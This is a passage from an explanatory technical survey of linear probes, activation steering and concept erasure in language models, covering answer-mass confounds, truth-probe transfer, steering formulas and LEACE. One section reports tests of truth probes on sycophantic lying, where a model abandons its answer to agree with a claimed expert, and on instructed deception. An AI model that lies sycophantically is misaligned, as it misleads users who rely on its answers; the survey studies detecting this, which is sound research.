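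Yu and colleagues define the mass of an answer as the total probability of all continuations that give that answer. Suppose a model asked for 17 + 25 writes "42" with probability 0.5, "The answer is 42" with probability 0.2, and "43" with probability 0.3. Then 42 has a mass of 0.7 and 43 has a mass of 0.3. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated the masses from the logits of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options.

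The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models with 4 and 12 billion. The questions came from ARC-Challenge (school science), BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench. Yu and colleagues appended each possible answer to its question and gave the probe the vector at the answer's last token.

Yu and colleagues then trained correctness probes on two sets of answer pairs. The correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one in the aligned set and much less in the conflicting set, but it had the positive label in both. On the same held-out questions, they selected the answer that each probe scored highest. As a baseline, they selected the answer whose text had the highest average log-probability per token.

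In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the aligned probe was more accurate than the baseline and the conflicting probe was less accurate. The identical labels therefore led to very different selections, depending on how correctness and mass were related in the training data, though the two probes did not necessarily choose opposite answers to every question.

The result is strong evidence that probes can use answer mass, but it doesn't show that the models lack a separate representation of correctness. Every correct answer has more mass than the incorrect one in the aligned set, and less in the conflicting set. If Kumar and colleagues are right, a probe may use a correlated feature like mass even when correctness can be read by itself. Training on equal numbers of aligned and conflicting pairs would test more directly whether the vectors represent correctness separately from mass.

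Yu and colleagues also trained probes without any correct answers. For each of 100 questions, they took the wrong answers with the most and the least mass and trained the probe to give the one with more mass a higher score. On new questions from ARC-Challenge, which have four options, these probes still usually selected the correct answer:

| Model | Baseline | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
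|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% |

On SafetyBench, the probes beat the baseline by 5 to 15 points. Since the training labels contained no information about correctness, this is the clearest evidence in the study that a probe for the model's preference can be mistaken for a correctness probe. But the baseline is fairly weak because it scores each answer without showing the model the other options, so the probes may not have done better than the model's own multiple-choice answers.

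A probe could also partly predict the model's preference before the model had seen an answer. Yu and colleagues measured the concentration of the model's answers to a question as the probability that two independent samples agree, which is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 in the arithmetic example. Linear probes on the vector at the end of the prompt correctly ranked two questions by concentration 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

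In the steering experiment, Yu and colleagues averaged the difference between Gemma-3-4B's vectors for correct and wrong answers, using questions on which the model favoured the correct one. They then added small multiples of this fixed vector while the model processed the answers to new questions. On both BBQ and SafetyBench, this shifted log-probability towards whichever answer the model had initially favoured, even when that answer was wrong. A vector built to promote correct answers therefore seems to have strengthened the model's existing preference.

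The choice of training questions also affects the vector. When Yu and colleagues averaged the same correct-minus-wrong difference over conflicting questions, the resulting vector pointed nearly opposite to the vector from aligned questions in a two-dimensional projection. The projection leaves out most of the space, but we would expect this reversal if much of the difference between the vectors reflects mass.

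The study is a preprint and, apart from one additional test, uses models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The steering reversal comes from the smallest of the four main models. The evidence is also weaker for free-form answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The aligned probe selected a correct answer for 78.7% of 188 test questions, and the conflicting probe did so for 70.7%. The aligned probe also did better in the four main models, but for Gemma-3-4B both probes beat the baseline.

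These findings concern properties of whole answers and may not carry over to word-level concepts such as male⇒female. If W is the output share, the model's own probabilities define the concept, so a probe that reads them is reading the concept. But if a person supplies the labels and the model's preferences usually agree with them, an accurate probe could be reading the preferences instead.

### Do truth probes carry over to new kinds of statement?

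If a probe reads truth, it should work on kinds of statements it wasn't trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trains probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tests them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B, probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they scored almost every false statement above almost every true one.

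A probe would make this error if it read whether the city and the country belong together, because a matching pair makes an ordinary statement true and a negated one false. But in the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds of statement. For arithmetic statements, probes were accurate only in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that results from a single layer can be misleading.

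Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of statements, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. Five of their datasets contain statements that are true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction or by ethical standards. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. But they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

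- In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.
- In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

The second test's labels depart from the ordinary meaning of truth. A probe that perfectly read factual truth would have an AUROC of 0 on them, and one that perfectly read compliance with the request would have an AUROC of 1. A result near 0.5 indicates that the probes did not reliably read either. The sycophancy result is a clearer failure for anyone who wants to use a truth probe to detect lies.

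Probes can transfer poorly even when a common direction exists. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, it performed well on every one. Training on a single dataset does not favor a general direction over one that works only on that dataset. Transfer to sycophantic lying also got worse after the 70-billion-parameter model was further trained for chat, with the AUROC of probes trained on the other types of truth falling from 0.74 to 0.62.

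The angle between two probes is an unreliable guide to transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes for different tasks mostly failed to transfer and that most pairs had a cosine below 0.5. But noise alone can produce a cosine of about 0.5 between two probes for the same concept. Ying and colleagues instead use

cos_Σ(β_A, β_B) = β_AᵀΣβ_B / √((β_AᵀΣβ_A)·(β_BᵀΣβ_B)),

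where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data, so it ignores differences along directions in which the embeddings hardly vary. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer performance, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

### What careful tests can establish

Success in a new domain is good evidence against a shortcut that works only in the training domain. To judge how good, one needs to know how well the wording alone predicts the labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains a classifier on short word sequences, without access to the model's vectors, and compares its accuracy on a new dataset with that of difference-in-means probes published by Marks and Tegmark for LLaMA-2:

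| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first case, wording predicts the label no better than chance, so the probes must be using something else in the model's vectors that carries over from numbers to translations. In the second case, wording predicts the wrong label every time, because replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the truth of a comparison but leaves the numbers unchanged. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe made nearly the same errors, while the larger model's probe was slightly better than chance. Training on both kinds of comparison removes this shortcut.

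A probe trained in one domain sometimes does better in a second domain than a probe trained there. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which used Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. A shortcut found only in the simple statements could not easily explain this, but answer mass could, because a model's preferences are correlated with the truth in both domains.

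Balanced data can rule out a particular rival explanation. A researcher would collect equal numbers of each combination of gender and profession, so that profession no longer predicts gender. Equal numbers are not always enough. In the four-point example, the maximum-margin probe uses the profession coordinate even though that coordinate is positive for half of the examples of each gender. Reporting accuracy separately for each combination would help expose such a probe. The corresponding test for correctness would include many questions on which the model prefers a wrong answer.

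A researcher can also edit the text, for example by changing a person's gender and keeping everything else the same. If the probe's score changes as it should, and does not change when only the person's profession changes, this is direct evidence that the probe responds to gender in those texts. Such pairs are easy to write for gender but harder for truth, because changing whether a statement is true usually changes its content too.

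A separate test is to intervene on the vector and see whether a direction affects the output. Ying and colleagues found that moving vectors along directions specific to one type of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Moving them along the direction that predicted truth across all types, which generalised best as a probe, slightly worsened the model's performance.

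## How is a representation edited by adding a probe direction?

Euclidean steering edits a representation by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector to it:

λ' = λ + t·β_W

A positive t moves the embedding towards the target value, W=1, and a negative t moves it towards the base value, W=0. The model then computes its output from λ' instead of λ. Most experiments apply the same formula to vectors at inner layers, and the remaining layers process the edited vector as usual.

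### The smallest step to a target score

The edit changes the probe's score from β·λ + b to β·λ + b + t‖β‖². To reach log-odds of s, one therefore needs

t = (s − b − β·λ) / ‖β‖².

The probe with β = (3, 4) and b = −1 gives the embedding λ = (1, −1) log-odds of −2. Raising the log-odds to 2 requires t = (2 + 1 + 1)/25 = 0.16, so we add 0.16·(3, 4) = (0.48, 0.64) to λ and get (1.48, −0.36). The probe's estimated probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88.

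The step (0.48, 0.64) is the shortest one that raises the score by 4. Any step δ that raises the score by 4 must satisfy β·δ = 4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, β·δ is at most ‖β‖·‖δ‖ = 5‖δ‖, so δ must have length at least 4/5 = 0.8, which is the length of (0.48, 0.64). The step (0, 1) also raises the score by 4, but its length is 1.

The length of the step depends on the probe's scale. Multiplying β and b by ten leaves the decision boundary unchanged but reduces the shortest step to log-odds of 2 from 0.8 to 0.44. On separable data, the ridge penalty partly sets this scale, so two probes with the same boundary can require different step lengths for the same target probability.

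The direction of the step depends on the units of the coordinates. Suppose a model stored twice the second coordinate, λ̃₂ = 2λ₂, and compensated for this elsewhere. The same probe would then have weights (3, 2), and adding them would move the original coordinates by (3, 1) instead of (3, 4). Adding the difference in means avoids this problem, because a difference between two embeddings describes the same movement in either set of units.

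### Fixed strengths, thresholds and several layers

The simplest variant adds the direction with the same strength for every input. Contrastive activation addition, a popular method from 2024, does this with the difference in means. An embedding already far on the target side moves as far as one on the wrong side, so a strength that suits one input can be too large or too small for another.

A threshold avoids some unnecessary edits. In their steering experiments, Gao and colleagues calculate the smallest sufficient step for each input and make no edit if the score already meets the target:

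t = max(0, (s − b − β·λ) / ‖β‖²).

If the target is 2, an embedding with a score of 3 does not change. Removing a concept uses a minimum instead of the maximum, so the edit can only lower the score.

One can also edit several layers in the same run. Gao and colleagues fit a separate probe at each layer and can skip layers where the probe is unreliable, for example where its validation accuracy on CounterFact is below 0.7. An edit at one layer changes the vectors at all later layers, so those layers may need a different step than they would without the earlier edit. Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention in 2023 to make answers more truthful. It works on a finer scale, editing the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens.

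A researcher can also use a probe to decide when to edit and a different vector to make the edit. Sadeghi and Becker tried this on 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, with "I don't know" as a permitted answer. They generated six answers per question and fitted a probe to predict whether any of them would be correct. When the probe predicted that none would be, they added a difference-in-means vector to steer the model towards abstaining.

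The goal was to turn wrong answers into abstentions without losing correct ones. The table compares this gated edit with a weaker edit that is applied on all questions and loses the same number of correct answers. Uncertain errors are wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when it answered the same question again.

| Model | Rise in abstention on uncertain errors, gated | Same cost, all questions edited |
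|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29 points | 25 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25 points | 12 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17 points | 15 points |

Gating clearly helped in Qwen but made little difference in the other two models. Even when Sadeghi and Becker steered every question at full strength, abstention rose by only 2 to 5 points on confident errors, meaning errors the model repeated in at least four of five samples.

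### Satisfying the probe without changing the model

The formula for t guarantees the probe's new score, but it doesn't account for how the model uses the vector. In the toy model with "father", "mother" and "friend", the step (0.48, 0.64) raises the probe's estimate from 0.12 to 0.88, but the true share of "mother" rises only from 0.12 to 0.14. The step changes the log-odds of "mother" against "father" by its inner product with γ_mother − γ_father, which is (0.48, 0.64)·(−1, 1) = 0.16, while it changes the probe's score by 4.

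Gao and colleagues report a 100% success rate for steering with RAPTOR probes on four datasets, both towards and away from the concept. They count an edit as successful if the same probe gives the edited vector a probability of at least 0.9999, or at most 0.0001 when steering away. They chose each step to reach this target, so the result mainly confirms that the program calculates and applies the steps correctly, and a probe trained on random labels would have had the same success rate.

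In the logs, between 54% and 83% of the combinations of layer and prompt needed an edit, depending on the dataset and direction. The median step length was between 3.6 and 12.4, but the longest step was 249. A step that long may move a vector far from anything the model normally produces, where the probe has no training data.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the probe's target does not guarantee good text, and they also tested the output separately. They steered the sentiment of continuations of 100 neutral film prompts, with three random seeds each, and had a language model score the results without being told which method produced them. RAPTOR gave stronger sentiment than GCS, a method that represents a concept by a distribution over directions, with similar quality and naturalness. This is better evidence that the edits work, but the comparison covers only valid outputs and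 doesn't include the difference in means.

### Why observed activations do not determine an edit's effect

A probe captures how a property varies across natural inputs, but steering depends on how the output changes when someone moves the vector. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the variation across inputs generally does not determine how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each of a model's vectors as a combination of a few active features out of thousands, each with its own direction.

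To illustrate the proof, suppose all natural vectors have a second coordinate of 0. One model outputs λ₁ and another outputs λ₁ + 5λ₂. The two outputs are equal on every natural input, so any probe, correlation or difference in means is the same for both models. But adding (1, −1) raises the first output by 1 and lowers the second by 4. When an edit moves a vector outside the range of natural variation, even the sign of the effect can't be determined from observations alone without further assumptions.

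The difference in means is an average of differences between the examples used to compute it, so it lies in the space of directions in which those examples vary. But a finite set of examples doesn't determine how the output changes between and beyond them.

With access to the model, one can calculate the gradient of the output, which gives the effect of a small edit directly. Guo and colleagues use it to split the gap between the change a linear probe predicts and the actual effect of a small edit into three parts:

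- The probe fits one slope across all prompts, while the model's sensitivity at each vector may be different. This part is zero if the output is linear.
- In natural data, other coordinates change along with the probe's score, but the edit may leave them alone. Suppose the output is λ₂, and λ₁ and λ₂ both have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. A probe that reads only λ₁ predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 0.8. The real effect is zero.
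- The size of the edit may vary with the model's sensitivity from prompt to prompt. This part disappears for a fixed edit, but it can matter for steering with a threshold.

Guo and colleagues compared the changes predicted by the probe and by the gradient in four pairings of a sparse autoencoder with GPT-2, Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1. The median ratio of the probe's prediction to the gradient's ranged from tens to hundreds. When they removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the output change in 91–97% of the removals that changed the output, compared with 17–35% for the probe.

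The probe's figure is below 50% partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature active at earlier tokens. The evaluation also compared prompts only within groups of at most 11, so a probe fitted to more varied data might do better. For small edits, though, a researcher can use the gradient to check any direction with little compute before steering with it.

### Is the best reading direction also the best editing direction?

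Early comparisons used two fixed directions, a trained probe's direction and the difference in means. According to Sadeghi and Becker, the 2023 work on inference-time intervention and the work of Marks and Tegmark both found that the difference in means can steer better than the probe. They also cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues for detecting and steering concepts, in which the two directions could detect concepts equally well but had different effects when used to edit representations.

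Such comparisons are hard to interpret if one direction disturbs the model more than the other, because a larger disturbance can also produce a larger change in the concept. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at a fixed side effect. They also tested many directions between the two extremes, using the family β_c, which approaches the difference in means as c grows. For each direction, the procedure was as follows:

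1. Scale it to length 1, multiply it by a set fraction of the length of the model's vector, and add it at a layer a little before the middle of the network.
2. Measure the KL divergence from the original to the edited next-token distribution on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, and take the average.
3. Repeat this at six strengths, and estimate the steering effect at the strength where the average divergence equals a fixed budget.

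The budget was the divergence on neutral text that the difference in means caused at one chosen strength. It was between 0.0013 and 0.0028, which means the model's predictions on that text changed very little.

On TruthfulQA questions, the steering effect for truthfulness was the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, the model read the start of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

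Probes worked best with c at about 1 to 3, but steering worked best with c between 10 and 316. The table gives the steering effect at three values of c as a multiple of the effect of the difference in means:

| Concept and model | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
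| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

For truthfulness, the most striking result was in Gemma, where the difference in means barely worked as a probe but steered the model more strongly than the direction with c = 1, which was an almost perfect probe.

For sentiment, the advantage of intermediate directions over the difference in means depended on the text used to compute the directions. Sadeghi and Becker computed them from up to 120 words of each review, but the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When they chose c on one half of the held-out reviews, the chosen direction had a 27–56% larger effect than the difference in means on the other half. When they computed the directions from the steering prompts instead, this advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and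 fell to 31% in Qwen. The effect at c = 1 also fell, to 22–54% of the effect of the difference in means.

The finding that directions closer to the difference in means steer better was much more robust. It held for all six combinations of model and concept with either set of texts, and for 59 of 60 combinations when they varied the layer. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA, where the difference in means did not steer towards truthfulness at all. The finding also held when they rotated the vector towards the direction instead of adding the direction, in the four combinations where the rotation could reach the budget.

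Much of the pattern can be explained by an approximation in which only the part of an edit along the difference in means changes the model's behaviour. The effect of editing along another direction, relative to editing along the difference in means, is then the cosine between the two directions multiplied by how many times larger an edit the budget allows. Directions near the LDA end had low cosines, and the budget allowed edits only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. For example, a cosine of 0.3 and an edit 1.4 times as large give a relative effect of 0.42.

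These predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects along the family. The predictions underestimated the effects for Gemma, where much of the difference in means seems to affect neither reading nor steering. They also underestimated the effects of intermediate sentiment directions in LLaMA and Qwen, so other parts of the vector can matter.

The probe direction and the difference in means differed less in their effects for the third concept, whether the model could answer a PopQA question correctly. In LLaMA, the best probe direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 points, compared with 44 for the difference in means. In Qwen and Gemma, the two were about equally effective. For this concept, the procedure for choosing the best probe selected values of c as high as 32, so the probe direction was closer to the difference in means.

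The measured effects are changes in log-probabilities. For truthfulness, adding the difference in means produced an average change of 0.33 to 0.60, which typically makes the true answer 1.4 to 1.8 times as likely relative to the best false one. This may not change which answer the model gives. Edits that cause equal divergence on neutral sentences may also disrupt longer answers by different amounts.

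Reading and editing directions also transfer differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map M from the vectors of model A to those of model B on neutral text, and another map R in the opposite direction. An edit δ in A becomes M·δ in B, but a probe β in A becomes Rᵀβ, because R has to map B's vector into A's space before β can score it.

The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. The transferred differences in means kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and this share was smaller than the probe's in 11 of 12 cases. But the two percentages measure different things, and all 12 cases come from the same three models, so this is only tentative evidence that directions for reading a concept transfer between models better than directions for changing it.

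### Why steering fails on some inputs

Steering can work on average and still have the opposite effect on many inputs. Braun added difference-in-means vectors at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat for 36 behaviours, such as personality traits, and tested each on 500 two-choice questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions overall, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

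Two properties of the training examples predicted which behaviours were hard to steer. The first is how similar their difference vectors are in direction. Each pair of examples gives one difference vector, which is the model's vector for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its vector for the answer that does not. The steering vector is the average of these differences. If two pairs have differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and its cosine with each difference is 0.32. Behaviours whose differences had a higher average cosine with the steering vector had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering moved the answer the wrong way.

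The other predictor is how far apart the two classes lie along the difference in means, relative to their spread. If the classes overlap widely, an edit that moves one class's mean onto the other's still leaves many individual vectors in the wrong place.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. This fits the correlations, but adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the individual differences agree much more without making the resulting vectors steer more reliably. An instruction that appears in every training prompt may add a large common difference that has little to do with the behaviour on the test questions. High agreement can therefore help identify behaviours that are easy to steer, but increasing it does not necessarily improve the vector.

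The experiment also shows why perfect separation is a poor predictor of whether steering will work. Braun fitted LDA to 1,000 vectors and then projected those same vectors onto the directions it found. The two classes hardly overlapped, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. However, the vectors had about 4,000 dimensions, and 1,000 examples in a space that large would usually be separable even if they were labelled at random.

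### Reasoning that a probe can judge but steering cannot improve

Choosing a better direction may not help if no fixed vector produces the desired behaviour. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility with a 3-million-parameter model they trained to solve arithmetic puzzles. The model has to combine some of six given numbers to reach a target, and it writes out each step of its search, including where it abandons an attempt and backtracks.

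In this set-up, one can check exactly whether the target is still reachable after each step. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, computing 10·50 = 500 is a good first step because 500 − 75 = 425. Computing 6·75 = 450 makes the target unreachable unless the model undoes that step. Nwadike and colleagues labelled each step this way and also recorded whether the final answer was correct.

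Linear probes predicted the correctness of the final answer well above chance early in the search, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with three kinds of vector: probe weights, differences in means, and vectors directly optimised to make a correct final answer more likely. They varied the layer, attention heads, token position and steering strength, and chose settings on validation data. They then compared answers to the same test problems with and without steering.

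None of the vectors consistently improved the model's answers. In one comparison on 256 problems, the difference in means corrected five answers and spoiled four, and the optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three. Probe weights added at all 22 attention heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering more often changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. The edits also changed the length of the model's output and how often it backtracked.

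The failure of the optimised vectors suggests that a mismatch between reading and editing directions is not the only problem. The vectors likely failed because the right next step depends on the numbers in each puzzle, so adding the same vector to every puzzle cannot supply it. For sentiment, by contrast, making positive words more likely is useful in almost any review. However, the result comes from one very small model, and tests on a few hundred problems could miss an improvement of about one percentage point.

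### When should the two directions agree?

At the last layer, if the probing assumption holds, adding a probe's direction changes the concept by the predicted amount, because the probe is also correct at the edited representation λ'. The edit can still change the probabilities of unrelated tokens.

For an approximate probe, adding t·β changes the log-odds within a counterfactual pair with difference vector δ by t·β·δ, while the probe predicts a change of t·‖β‖². The fraction of the predicted change that occurs is therefore β·δ/‖β‖². This is 1 when β = δ, but only 0.04 for the probe (3, 4) in the toy model. If it is negative, the edit changes the log-odds in the wrong direction.

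At inner layers there is no such formula, but LDA and the difference in means point in the same direction exactly when multiplying the difference in means by the within-class covariance matrix changes only its length. This can happen even if the classes are not round. For example, if they are a hundred times more variable in the second coordinate than in the first, but the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the means differ only in the first, both methods give (1, 0). The directions differ when variation along the difference in means is correlated with variation in other directions. This is less likely to matter when the examples differ in little besides the concept, like the paired answers that Herbster and colleagues used.

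Even when the two directions agree, both may be poor for editing, because both can pick up a feature that is only correlated with the concept. For example, the correctness vector of Yu and colleagues strengthened whichever answer the model already preferred. A direct test of an edit measures the model's output on new prompts and compares it with the output after adding a random direction that has the same side effect. In the PopQA experiment, the difference in means raised abstention on uncertain errors by 44 points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while random directions raised it by 7, 9 and 1.

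## How is a concept erased so that no linear probe can find it?

Concept erasure changes embeddings so that no linear probe can predict the concept with a lower loss than a constant guess. Steering pushes an embedding along a probe's direction, whereas erasure uses that direction to identify what to remove. Researchers erase concepts to stop a classifier from using an attribute such as gender, or to test whether a model relies on a concept, as in amnesic probing.

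### Projecting out one probe after another

The most direct approach is to fit a probe and subtract each embedding's projection onto its weight vector:

λ' = λ − β(β·λ)/‖β‖²

Projecting out a probe's direction gives every embedding the same score on that probe. The probe is then useless, but a newly fitted one may still work. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore fit another probe to the projected embeddings, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. They call this iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

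One round is seldom enough because the class means usually still differ afterwards. The projection turns the mean difference δ = μ₁ − μ₀ into δ − β(β·δ)/‖β‖², which is zero only if β is parallel to δ. In the earlier example of two correlated Gaussian classes, δ = (1, 0) and the best probe is β = (1, −0.8). Removing that direction leaves a mean difference of (0.39, 0.49), and a new probe is 59% accurate, compared with 80% for the first. A second round erases the concept, but it also moves every embedding to the origin because the example has only two dimensions.

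Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word embeddings with one fixed vector per word. At first, a linear classifier perfectly separated words associated with men from words associated with women. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and to 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, from pairs such as "woman" and "man", only lowered it to 80.7%. Running many rounds also damages other information. When the researchers used 300 classifiers on biographies encoded by the language model BERT, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

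INLP needs further rounds because the class means still differ, so one can instead project out the mean difference δ itself. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that this single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

### The smallest edit that erases a concept

Projecting out δ is one of many edits that work. *LEACE* identifies all the affine ones, those of the form λ' = Pλ + a with a fixed matrix P and vector a. Such a map sends the class means to Pμ₁ + a and Pμ₀ + a, which differ by Pδ. Because a linear probe can beat a constant guess only if the means differ, the map erases the concept if and only if Pδ = 0.

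Setting every embedding to zero also satisfies this condition, so Belrose and colleagues look for the map that changes the embeddings least, as measured by the average squared distance between λ and λ'. With μ as the overall mean and Σ as the covariance matrix, it has three steps:

1. Whiten the embeddings by subtracting μ and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2). Every direction now has a variance of 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
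2. Project out the whitened mean difference, u = Σ^(−1/2)δ.
3. Undo the whitening by multiplying by Σ^(1/2) and adding μ.

To see why this is the smallest edit, we can rotate the whitened coordinates so that the first axis points along u. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of the rotated ones, and an eraser may use all of them except the first. The others are uncorrelated with the first, so they can't help predict it linearly. The best approximation of each original coordinate therefore drops the first term and keeps the rest. This holds for each original coordinate separately, so the same map is best under any inner product. Unlike the step in Euclidean steering, the map doesn't depend on the units of the coordinates.

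For a binary concept, the three steps combine into one formula:

λ' = λ − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(λ − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction is a single number whose numerator is the score of the discriminant probe, β = Σ⁻¹δ, minus the average score. LEACE measures the concept with this probe and subtracts it along the difference in means. This moves every embedding onto the probe hyperplane that passes through μ. Replacing Σ with the within-class covariance matrix gives the same result, because it changes only the length of Σ⁻¹δ, which cancels in the fraction.

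In the Gaussian example, Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and δ = (1, 0), so Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.8) and the fraction equals λ₁ − 0.8λ₂ for centred embeddings. LEACE subtracts this multiple of δ, which turns (λ₁, λ₂) into (0.8λ₂, λ₂) and so replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second. Projecting out δ sets the first coordinate to zero instead. Both edits erase the concept, but if the classes are equally common, the average squared change is 0.61 for LEACE and 1.25 for the projection.

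If the label of every text is known, shifting each class so that its mean moves to μ makes an even smaller edit, with an average squared change of 0.25 in the example. LEACE needs labels only for fitting and can then edit unlabelled texts.

### Gender in BERT and parts of speech in language models

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of biographies labelled with gender and profession. After LEACE removed a single dimension, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often it correctly classified women and men of the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084 (root mean square over professions).

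But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the mean embeddings of women and men over all biographies but not within each profession. If women's mean is higher than men's among nurses and lower among engineers, the differences can cancel across the whole dataset, but a classifier can still use them within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this problem and, in their fairness experiments, trained each INLP probe on one randomly chosen profession.

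The choice of eraser can also change what a researcher concludes about a model. Belrose and colleagues repeated an amnesic-probing experiment that removes part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from one layer of BERT at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and damaged word prediction most at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. Most of INLP's effect at layer 6 therefore probably came from removing information other than part of speech.

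Erasing a concept at every layer requires fitting the erasers in layer order, because each edit shifts the class means at later layers. In concept scrubbing, Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it, run the edited vectors through that layer, and fit the next eraser to the result. They used this to remove part-of-speech information from early LLaMA and Pythia models. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text (lower is better). SAL is an orthogonal projection, which for a binary concept projects out δ.

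| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues see strong evidence here that the models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the random control removes as many dimensions as the eraser but not necessarily as much variance. Also, in three of the four Pythia models, scrubbing with LEACE made predictions worse than those based on word frequencies alone, which ignore context. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not do that, so the edits probably disrupted other processing too.

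LEACE also caused a practical problem during scrubbing. An orthogonal projection never lengthens a centred vector, but LEACE can. In the Gaussian example, it turns (0, 1) into (0.8, 1). Over many layers, the vectors in some models grew without limit. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by averaging the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection, using weights that keep the total variance from rising. The average still erases the concept, because both matrices send δ to zero.

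### Moving one class onto the other

Erasure is unsuitable when one value of the concept is undesirable. A model that can no longer tell toxic text from harmless text might produce more toxic text. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) instead move the embeddings of one class onto the other, which they leave unchanged. They prove that the smallest affine edit that makes the class means equal adds μ₁ − μ₀ to every embedding with W=0. Euclidean steering often uses this same difference in means, and here its strength is exactly 1.

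Singh and colleagues also derive the smallest affine edit that makes the covariances equal as well:

λ' = μ₁ + A(λ − μ₀), with A = Σ₀^(−1/2)(Σ₀^(1/2)Σ₁Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2)Σ₀^(−1/2)

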